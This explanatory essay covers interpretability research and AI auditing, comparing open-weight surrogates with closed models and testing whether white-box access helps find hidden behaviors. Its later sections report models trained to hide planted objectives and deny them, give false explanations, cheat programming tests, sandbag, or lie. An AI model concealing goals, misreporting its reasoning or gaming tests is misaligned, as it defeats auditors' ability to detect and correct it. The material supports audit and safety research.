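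Cammarata once accepted this explanation and now rejects it. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

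He believes that most neurons that appear to have several functions started with one and developed the others from it. For example, a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

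The essay attracted both enthusiasm and criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objects that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

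Potts' objection has lost some force since then. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes measurements that Cammarata and four colleagues published in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. That is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, the group switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

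Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has the same effect in two contexts that have little in common. It adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

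There is less evidence for the largest models. Tigges and colleagues measured a model with about one-eightieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their 92.2% figure also excludes an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because someone can read each part of a system without understanding the whole. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and needs 286,000 of them for each token. Even with an accurate label for every neuron, a researcher would have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one token. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

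If Cammarata is right, researchers could start work on a new open-weight model without first training a sparse autoencoder for it. They could also compare models by what their neurons do, such as by looking for neurons in Llama and Kimi that both add "John", even if the two respond to somewhat different text. They would still need Claude's weights to look for one there.

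## Testing open models as stand-ins for closed ones

An auditor without Claude's weights can still look for evidence that findings from open-weight models apply to Claude. She can ask open and closed models the same questions and measure how closely their responses agree. She can also look at outsiders' attempts to reproduce, on open-weight models, findings that a company published about its own model's internals.

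### What token probabilities reveal

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to find out when researchers can study an open-weight model as a surrogate for a closed one. Its main test is BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions, each with a short passage and a true-or-false answer.

A chat window returns only the answer. Some paid interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and from these the group calculated the log-odds:

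*ℓ* = log *P*("true") − log *P*("false").

A model that gives "true" 95% and "false" 5% has log-odds of 2.94. Negative log-odds mean that it prefers "false".

This number says a little about the model's internals. To score a token, a model multiplies its final activations *z* by that token's unembedding vector *u*. It then rescales all the scores so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling affects "true" and "false" equally, so it cancels out in the subtraction:

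*ℓ* = *z* · (*u*_true − *u*_false).

An outsider who can't see the vector *z* can measure its component along one direction, but this gives her only one number about a vector that has thousands.

To find out what an answer depends on, the group deleted one piece of the prompt at a time and measured the change. This is leave-one-out attribution:

Δ*ℓ*ᵢ = *ℓ*(whole prompt) − *ℓ*(prompt without piece *i*).

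Suppose two models are given the sentence "The Louvre, in Paris, is France's most visited museum" and asked whether the Louvre is in France. Both assign a probability of 95% to "true".

| Word deleted | Model A: *P*("true") | Model A: attribution | Model B: *P*("true") | Model B: attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | | 95% | |
| "Paris" | 60% | 2.54 | 94% | 0.19 |
| "France's" | 94% | 0.19 | 60% | 2.54 |
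| "most" | 95% | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Models A and B give the same answer, but A relies on the city and B on the name of the country. A researcher who studied A might correctly conclude that it used its knowledge of where Paris is, but she would be wrong to conclude the same about B.

The group measured agreement between a surrogate *S* and a target *T* at three levels. Each score is a squared correlation, *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line function of the other's can explain.

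| Level | Score | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | *r*² between *ℓ* in *S* and *ℓ* in *T*, over all questions | Token probabilities |
| Attribution | *r*² between Δ*ℓ* in *S* and Δ*ℓ* in *T*, over all deletions | Token probabilities |
| Mechanism | *r*² between an internal signal in *S* and the same signal in *T* | Internals of both models |

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

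When the group deleted whole sentences, the median pair of models scored 0.72 for agreement on predictions and 0.45 for agreement on attributions. All 55 pairs agreed more on predictions than on attributions. The same was true in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven settings, including tests with three or four possible answers. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced the attribution score to 0.17.

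Random variation explains little of the disagreement. The group calculated from repeat runs that even the noisiest pair could have scored 0.91 for attribution. The partial agreement is also real. When the group looked only at sentences in the passages, the median score was 0.40, and it fell to 0.02 when they shuffled the attributions among comparable sentences.

The gap between the two scores is harder to interpret, because agreement on the right answer raises the prediction score. Suppose two models' log-odds average +5 on questions where the answer is "true" and −5 where it is "false", with equal numbers of each. Within each group, each model's log-odds vary independently of the other's, with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation over all questions is still 25/(25 + 9) = 0.74, so *r*² is 0.54, even though the models agree only on which answer is right. Attributions largely avoid this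 problem because they are differences, so the averages cancel.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group.

| BoolQ questions included | Prediction | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "true" and both models got it right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "false" and both models got it right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

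Most of the gap disappears once the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses when both models are right. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal somewhat, since keeping only correct answers cuts off part of the range of log-odds. Still, the table shows that models mostly share the answer itself, which rules out the simplest reading of the study, that they make similar fine-grained estimates of how likely an answer is and differ only in their reasons.

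For an auditor, the attribution score matters more than the gap. When the group compared a model it ran itself with one it could only query, the median score was 0.40 for sentences and 0.13 for words. A surrogate is therefore a fair guide to which sentences affect another model's output, but not to which words do.

The prediction score is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Pairs that ranked high on prediction also ranked high on attribution (rank correlation 0.94), so the auditor can start with the open-weight model whose answers best match the target's.

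The models differed more in how they responded to changed instructions. The group rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question, for 400 questions from a reasoning test. Better instructions raised the average agreement between the models' predictions from 0.39 to 0.48. But the resulting changes in one model hardly matched those in another, with an average *r*² of 0.09. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both built by OpenAI, scored only about 0.10.

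### Why similar attention patterns can mislead

For five open-weight models, the group could also compare internals. One signal was attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on every earlier token. Researchers often interpret these weights as showing which parts of the text the model is using.

The five models had very similar maps, with a median *r*² of 0.90 between models for average attention to each sentence. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, attended to much the same text as the others. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

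One reason is that attention is never negative. A sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" can receive equal attention while pushing the answer in opposite directions. When the group considered only the size of each sentence's effect, not its direction, average attention explained 20% of the variation, or 14% for sentences in the passage.

The group also measured how deleting a sentence changed the final activations. If Δ*z* is that change and *v* is *u*_true − *u*_false, then

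Δ*ℓ* = ‖Δ*z*‖ × ‖*v*‖ × cos(Δ*z*, *v*).

The first factor is the size of the change, and the last is its alignment with *v*, the direction that decides the answer. A deletion can change the activations a lot without changing the answer if the change is perpendicular to *v*. Models agreed well on size (0.84) but poorly on alignment (0.20).

Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an access–validity inversion. The signals that required white-box access looked the same from model to model but revealed little about what caused the answers. The deletion test, which needs only black-box access plus token probabilities, measured the causes directly.

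This matters for anyone doing white-box work on a surrogate. If an auditor finds that Llama and Qwen attend to the same sentences and infers that GPT-4o does too, she may well be right but still be wrong about which sentence produced GPT-4o's answer. Deleting sentences from GPT-4o's own prompt would give better evidence, and takes about 31,000 queries for all of BoolQ.

The result doesn't discredit white-box methods in general. Part of it comes from including instructions among the deleted sentences, since removing an instruction changes the activations a lot but the answer very little. For sentences in the passage, the size of the activation change in one model explained 43% of the variation in how much a sentence mattered to another model. The group also didn't test activation patching, probes or steering vectors. Patching is a causal test, so it is more like the deletion test than like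 a map of attention.

### When a surrogate picks the right sentence

The average is 0.40, but results vary widely between questions. To find the questions on which a surrogate can be trusted, the group ranked them by "support", meaning how strongly the surrogate's own answer depends on a single sentence in the passage. An auditor can calculate support without querying the closed model.

Qwen 2.5 14B identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o for 82% of questions in the top third by support and 47% of the rest. Chance would give 29% on the top third, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%. Results were similar for other target models and for a second surrogate, Llama 3.1 8B. Ranking questions by the surrogate's confidence did not help, because a model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

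The method works mainly when the surrogate answers "true", because a passage usually states a true answer in one sentence. A false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, so there is no sentence to delete.

Qwen is also a poor surrogate when a closed or hosted model makes a mistake that Qwen doesn't, which is where an auditor would most want a surrogate to work. When the other model got a high-support question wrong and Qwen got it right, the two shared a top sentence only 40–49% of the time. When both gave the same wrong answer, they shared one 66–80% of the time. So a surrogate can help explain a closed model's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

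### Which of the eleven models were closed

Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were actually closed, and all three date from 2025 or earlier. The group lacked the hardware to run three of the Llama models, so it used them through an interface and counted them as closed, although anyone can download them. As a result, half of the 30 pairs that the study labels open–closed consist of two open-weight models.

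The group left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because their interfaces return no token probabilities. An auditor could estimate Claude's probabilities by asking the same question many times, but only for questions where its answers vary. Some of GPT-4.1's log-odds exceeded 30, so the less likely answer would come up less than once in ten trillion tries.

Every test was multiple choice. A long reply or an agent's hours-long task has no single pair of tokens to compare. The researchers also couldn't see inside the closed models, so the mechanism scores compare open-weight models only with each other. Comparing a mechanism in a closed model with one in an open model requires a company to publish what it found in its own model.

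### Introspection in Claude and in open-weight models

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. To make a steering vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector at one layer and asked whether it detected anything. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

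Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open-weight models then available.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts tested | 50 | 821 | 821 |
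| Reports an injection, best layer | Not given separately | 54% | 32% |
| Also names the concept, best layer | About 20% | 14% | 13% |
| False alarms | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because those for Qwen and Llama are averages over several injection strengths and leave out garbled replies, while Claude's is for its best setting. Still, all three models had a modest success rate and no false alarms.

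The open-weight models also showed a new pattern in their wrong guesses. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess. Lindsey had seen a hint of this in Claude. When a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals reported injections that hadn't happened, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

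Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control that weakens the original interpretation. In some trials, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Claude's pattern in the original test, often reported injections in these trials too. The models still couldn't tell the altered prompts from injections when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain these results without introspection.

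Nobody outside Anthropic can run that control on the Claude models Lindsey tested, because it requires changing their activations. He did show that Claude could copy out a sentence while naming a concept he had injected over the same words, so it can distinguish the concept from the text in at least one setting. That was a different test, so Claude might still pass or fail the control.

Not every open-weight model reproduced the effect. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection. But *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a clear signal in the same model by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and giving it a document on how introspection might work. With that document, the model distinguished injected trials from normal ones with 89% accuracy.

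The main subject was a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Without the document, an injection raised its probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change too small to notice from reading its replies. With the document, the probability was 40% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" in the later layers that faded just before the output. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document had the opposite effect and cut accuracy from 75% to 38%. A failure to reproduce a company's finding may therefore be due to the prompt.

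### Whether scale or training explains introspection

Lindsey's two most capable models performed best, which suggests that scale matters. But among his other models, performance wasn't closely related to capability, and Llama 3.1 405B detected fewer injections than the smaller Qwen3 235B.

The evidence for training is stronger. The base versions of Claude that Lindsey tested reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by a group that included Anthropic researchers, found the same in the base version of Gemma 3 27B.

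The group then used the published checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B to find out when the ability appears. After training on example replies, the model's false alarm rate was 12 percentage points higher than its detection rate. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, the detection rate was 10 points higher than the false alarm rate. The group reproduced the effect by training on 5,000 such pairs, which gave a 14-point difference, but not when they shuffled the pairs, which gave a 1-point difference.

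Later training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 11% to 64%, with false alarms at 7%. A detection rate measured on one company's model therefore partly reflects how that company trained it to talk about itself, and there is little reason to expect the same rate in another company's model.

### Emotion vectors in Claude, Gemma and Apertus

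In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in a pattern similar to one psychologists have found in people. They had it write 205,200 short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions, and averaged its activations to get a vector for each emotion. The vectors differed most along an axis that correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81). The second axis correlated with ratings of arousal, or how excited rather than calm each emotion is (0.66). Steering with these vectors changed Claude's behavior and made misconduct such as blackmail more common.

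*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the published method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) used two small models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and about 1,500 stories from each.

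| Model | Correlation with pleasantness | Correlation with arousal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, best layer | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Pleasantness replicated in all three open-weight models. The evidence for arousal is weaker than the table suggests. Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated, because it appeared as a separate axis only in later layers and with the full set of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. In the two small models, the correlation for arousal also depended on which model wrote the stories. The figures in the table come from Gemma's stories; with Apertus's, the correlation was no higher than 0.21 in either model.

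The models also differed in where they represent pleasantness. In Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then fell. In Apertus, it was near zero through the first half of the network and passed 0.60 only at layer 21 of 32. A monitor built for Claude's later layers would have read the wrong layers in Gemma 4, even though the peak correlations are almost identical.

These matches may not reflect a shared mechanism. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a test with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. Averages of these vectors reproduced much of the evidence that emotions can be read from activations, even for stories that never name the emotion. Unhappy stories use unhappy vocabulary, so the pattern may come from the text itself, as in the dead salmon problem. Hollowell found something similar inside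 Gemma, where the correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48 before the first layer. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18 at that point, so the network does seem to build its representation of arousal itself.

Word vectors can't explain Anthropic's steering results, so steering is the most informative experiment to repeat. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tried it. Outside researchers have so far reproduced the part of the finding that has the simplest alternative explanation, but not the part about behavior.

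A base model and an 8-billion-parameter model both have the pleasantness axis, so it requires neither assistant training nor great size. The cause of the remaining differences is unclear because Gemma 2 differs from Claude in developer, data, architecture and training stage, and Hollowell also used different stories.

### What a result on an open-weight model licenses

Suppose again that a university group has used probes, patching and controls to show that Llama 3.1 405B tracks whether its own statements are false. The auditor's conclusions about Claude Fable 5.2 depend on what other evidence she has.

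| Evidence | What she can say about Claude |
| --- | --- |
| The result in Llama alone | Language models can work this way, so it is worth looking for in Claude |
| The same result in models from several other developers | Claude probably tracks falsehood too, in some form |
| Claude also behaves as the finding predicts | The finding is a reasonable explanation of Claude's behavior, though others may fit |
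| Someone has repeated the experiment on Claude's activations | Claude does or doesn't do this |

She can't use Llama to infer which layer of Claude would represent falsehood, how often Claude would do so, or whether a particular probe would work on it. Those details varied between open-weight models in both cases above. The second row is most convincing when it is based on interventions, as it is for the lookback mechanism, and much less convincing when it is based on attention maps.

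A negative result transfers even less well. If Qwen2.5 72B shows no sign of an ability, the cause may be its training or the wording of the prompt, so an auditor can't rule out a dangerous tendency in Claude just because an open-weight model doesn't show it.

The two replication cases also give the auditor reason to be cautious about the word "probably". In both, researchers started with a known finding about Claude and reproduced at least part of it in open-weight models. The auditor needs to infer from open-weight models to a closed one. Open-weight models may have many properties that Claude lacks, and replications of Anthropic's findings would never reveal them. To estimate how often findings carry over to closed models, a company would have to test a full list of open-weight results on its own model and publish the failures too.

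Michaelov and colleagues apply a stricter standard to scientific papers. They consider a closed model never sufficient for research on internal mechanisms, and an open-weight model sufficient only sometimes. By that standard, the auditor's first three rows are grounds for asking Anthropic for access, and only the fourth is a finding about Claude.

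## What access to internals adds to an audit

Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals, so the case for access depends on what a well-designed black-box audit would miss. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly by planting a behavior in an open-weight model and seeing whether an auditor can find it.

### The argument that black-box access isn't enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the case for more access. The 21 authors include David Bau, who directs NDIF. They make several objections to audits that use only inputs and outputs:

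- An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so she will probably miss failures that rare inputs trigger, such as backdoors.
- She can't study the model separately from the filters around it.
- A developer who knows her test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.
- If she asks the model to explain a decision, its explanation may not match the real cause.

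White-box access would help in three ways. First, it would allow stronger attacks, meaning inputs designed to make the model fail. Gradients show which changes to an input would make a harmful reply more likely, so the auditor doesn't have to search blindly. She can get part of this benefit without access to a closed model's internals. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-based search on an open model and reusing the resulting text.

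The second is fine-tuning, because a little further training can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show. The third is interpretability, which the group illustrates with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said he was conservative or liberal, the model couldn't be adjusting its answers to his politics. That would be stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model's activations will almost always reflect something the user has just said, so this test would rarely rule out sycophancy.

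The group also wants auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur take a more moderate position and consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It works on any kind of model, shows how the system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since a minimum can still be insufficient. How much deeper access adds to an audit remains an open question.

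Three studies from 2026 provide quantitative evidence on parts of that question. They test the claims about interpretability, unreliable explanations and cheating developers, but not those about attacks or fine-tuning.

### Pando: models with a known hidden rule

A white-box tool can look useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input lists ten facts, or fields, and the rule uses one to four of them.

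In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The fields include how closely people are watching, whether the system keeps logs and how risky the request is. A model might answer yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. The other two scenarios are about buying cars and choosing films.

The group trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a confident but false explanation that cites only fields the rule doesn't use.

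Every auditing method received the same ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions. One black-box method also received the model's own explanation, which the group obtained by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. Each white-box method also received the output of one interpretability tool on those ten inputs. GPT-5.1 then guessed the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's decisions.

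| What the auditor received besides the ten examples | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
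| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked best. It clearly beat every internal method except relevance patching, an attribution method, over which its lead was within the margin of error (about two points on each figure). When the explanations were false, asking the model was worse than looking at the examples alone.

Only the two attribution methods helped when explanations were absent or false. Relevance patching added 4.7 points when explanations were absent and 3.7 when they were false, and plain gradients added 2.9 and 2.6. Results with the other tools were within about two points of results with no tool.

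Attribution helped more with identifying the fields in a rule than with predicting decisions. When models gave no explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4 out of 100 for identifying the fields, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone. But knowing that the risk score matters isn't enough to tell whether the threshold is 70 or 40. For rules with four fields, prediction accuracy was only 60.8% with relevance patching and 57.2% without it.

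Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2% in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which field the model was reading, whether or not it used that field.

They also derived a limit on what any white-box tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *X* a new input, *Y* the model's decision on it and *W* the tool's output. Then

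gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* beyond what the auditor already has. If the explanation states the whole rule, *I* is zero and the tool can add nothing. If *W* supplies 0.01 units of information (a fair coin flip contains 0.69), the gain can be at most 7 percentage points. The limit applies to an ideal auditor who makes full use of everything she receives.

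### How far Pando's results reach

White-box access helps most when the auditor has little other information. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching's lead grew to about ten points when explanations were absent or false, and it shrank with more examples.

A good guess about the form of the rule can help as much as access to internals. The group also tested a simple program that only searched for decision trees that fit the ten examples, without using internals or a language model. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. Real auditors seldom know what form the hidden behavior takes, so they can't count on this advantage.

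Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent work for about 25 hours to improve the auditing method, which cost around $600. The agent tried 78 variants and ended one or two points ahead of relevance patching, a difference mostly within the margin of error.

The group argues that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder cases. That is reasonable for the tools that added nothing, but the test may underrate white-box access. Every decision in Pando follows the hidden rule, so an auditor can learn a good deal about it from even ten random examples, but would probably learn nothing that way about a backdoor that one input in a million triggers. The test also used sparse autoencoders that Google had published for Gemma 2, rather than ones trained on the altered copies.

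### AuditBench: finding behaviors without knowing what to look for

Pando's auditor knows that a rule exists and which ten fields it might use. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the auditor has to work out what kind of behavior to look for. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another invents citations when asked about AI safety.

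The group planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behavior. It then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger version also penalized confessions.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt.

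| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three most successful setups did not need access to internals. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

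The white-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, with the same milder training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confessions, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

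These averages include the steering tool, which often produced false confessions from the models and misled the agent. The other four white-box tools average about 39%, roughly three points higher than ordinary chat.

Anyone who can read a model's activations can also prompt it, so it would be wrong to conclude that black-box access is better than white-box access. The black-box tools beat ordinary chat only when they had a helper model. The white-box tools mostly worked from 50 general prompts the group had fixed in advance. An auditor who used a helper model to choose prompts and then read the activations might do better than either approach alone.

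Some black-box tools may also be unavailable for a closed model. For instance, an auditor who wants the model to complete raw text must be able to leave out the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, but a company's interface may always add them.

### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

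The same kind of tool did help with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed activity related to regulation and led the agent to ask about it. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the black-box tools that used a helper.

No white-box tool helped the agent audit a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behavior by having the model write the user's messages. The users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed whom the model had learned to flatter.

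Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the group expects more capable agents to make better use of the tools. It also warns that a model trained on one narrow behavior may have clearer traces of it in its internals than a model that develops the behavior gradually.

Human auditors have played similar games. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. The team that failed had only black-box access. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the game doesn't show that access to the internals explains their success. In AISI's sandbagging game, black-box access was not enough to identify the models that underperformed on purpose.

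### Trading access for data or computing

An auditor who can't get activations might ask for something else instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what such a trade would cost her. They describe an auditor's resources with three numbers:

- access, *ℓ*, which runs from the model's answer alone, through its output probabilities, to one or more hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output;
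- data, *n*, the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing, *p*, the number of parameters in the probe that makes the auditor's judgment.

For each combination, they trained probes and recorded the best audit quality achieved, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). Two resources are interchangeable to the extent that the auditor can replace some of one with some of the other and keep *P* the same. *P* is a lower bound on the audit quality possible with those resources, because a better probe design might exist.

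The researchers tested this on three kinds of audit. The first estimates how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. When the probe was large enough, more data reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a property of the classifier's outputs.

The second audit tries to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different question. The group measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random manipulated answer higher than a random honest one, which is 0.50 for guessing. With only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the probe never beat guessing, however much data it had. On average, adding output probabilities raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding all the hidden layers raised it by about another 0.11, to about 0.69. This supports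 Casper and colleagues' concern about developers who game black-box tests, although even with full access the probe detected the cheating only modestly well.

The third audit detects lies in four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The first hidden layer added an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 with the full set of transcripts.

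"Computing" here means only the size of a small probe, with at most 30,000 parameters per layer in the lie detection test. The study therefore doesn't show how much an auditor would gain from more GPU-hours spent on patching or fine-tuning.

### One audit with different resources

Suppose a consumer agency asks the auditor to check 10,000 replies from a customer service assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four models in the lie detection test, and that 100 of the replies are lies. She trains a probe on transcripts labeled honest or deceptive, then sets its threshold so that it flags 5% of the 9,900 honest replies, or 495.

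The table uses Goyal and colleagues' averages over the language models they tested. The conversion from AUROC to a number of lies assumes that the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width.

| Access | Training transcripts | AUROC | Lies caught out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | 100 | 0.73 | 22 |
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 | 57 |
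| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 | 63 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 | 90 |
| All tested layers, but a new kind of lie | 3,000 | 0.67 | 15 |

With thirty times as many transcripts but no hidden layers, the auditor does almost as well as she would with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. So she would lose little if the company offered her the extra transcripts instead of access to that layer, but she needs both to reach 90. She doesn't need access to the whole model, because the layer nearest the output provides nearly all the benefit. A company might find it easier to release that layer's activations than to grant full white-box access.

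How well more data can substitute for access to a model's internals depends on the model. With only the text of the replies, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the lack of access to its layers.

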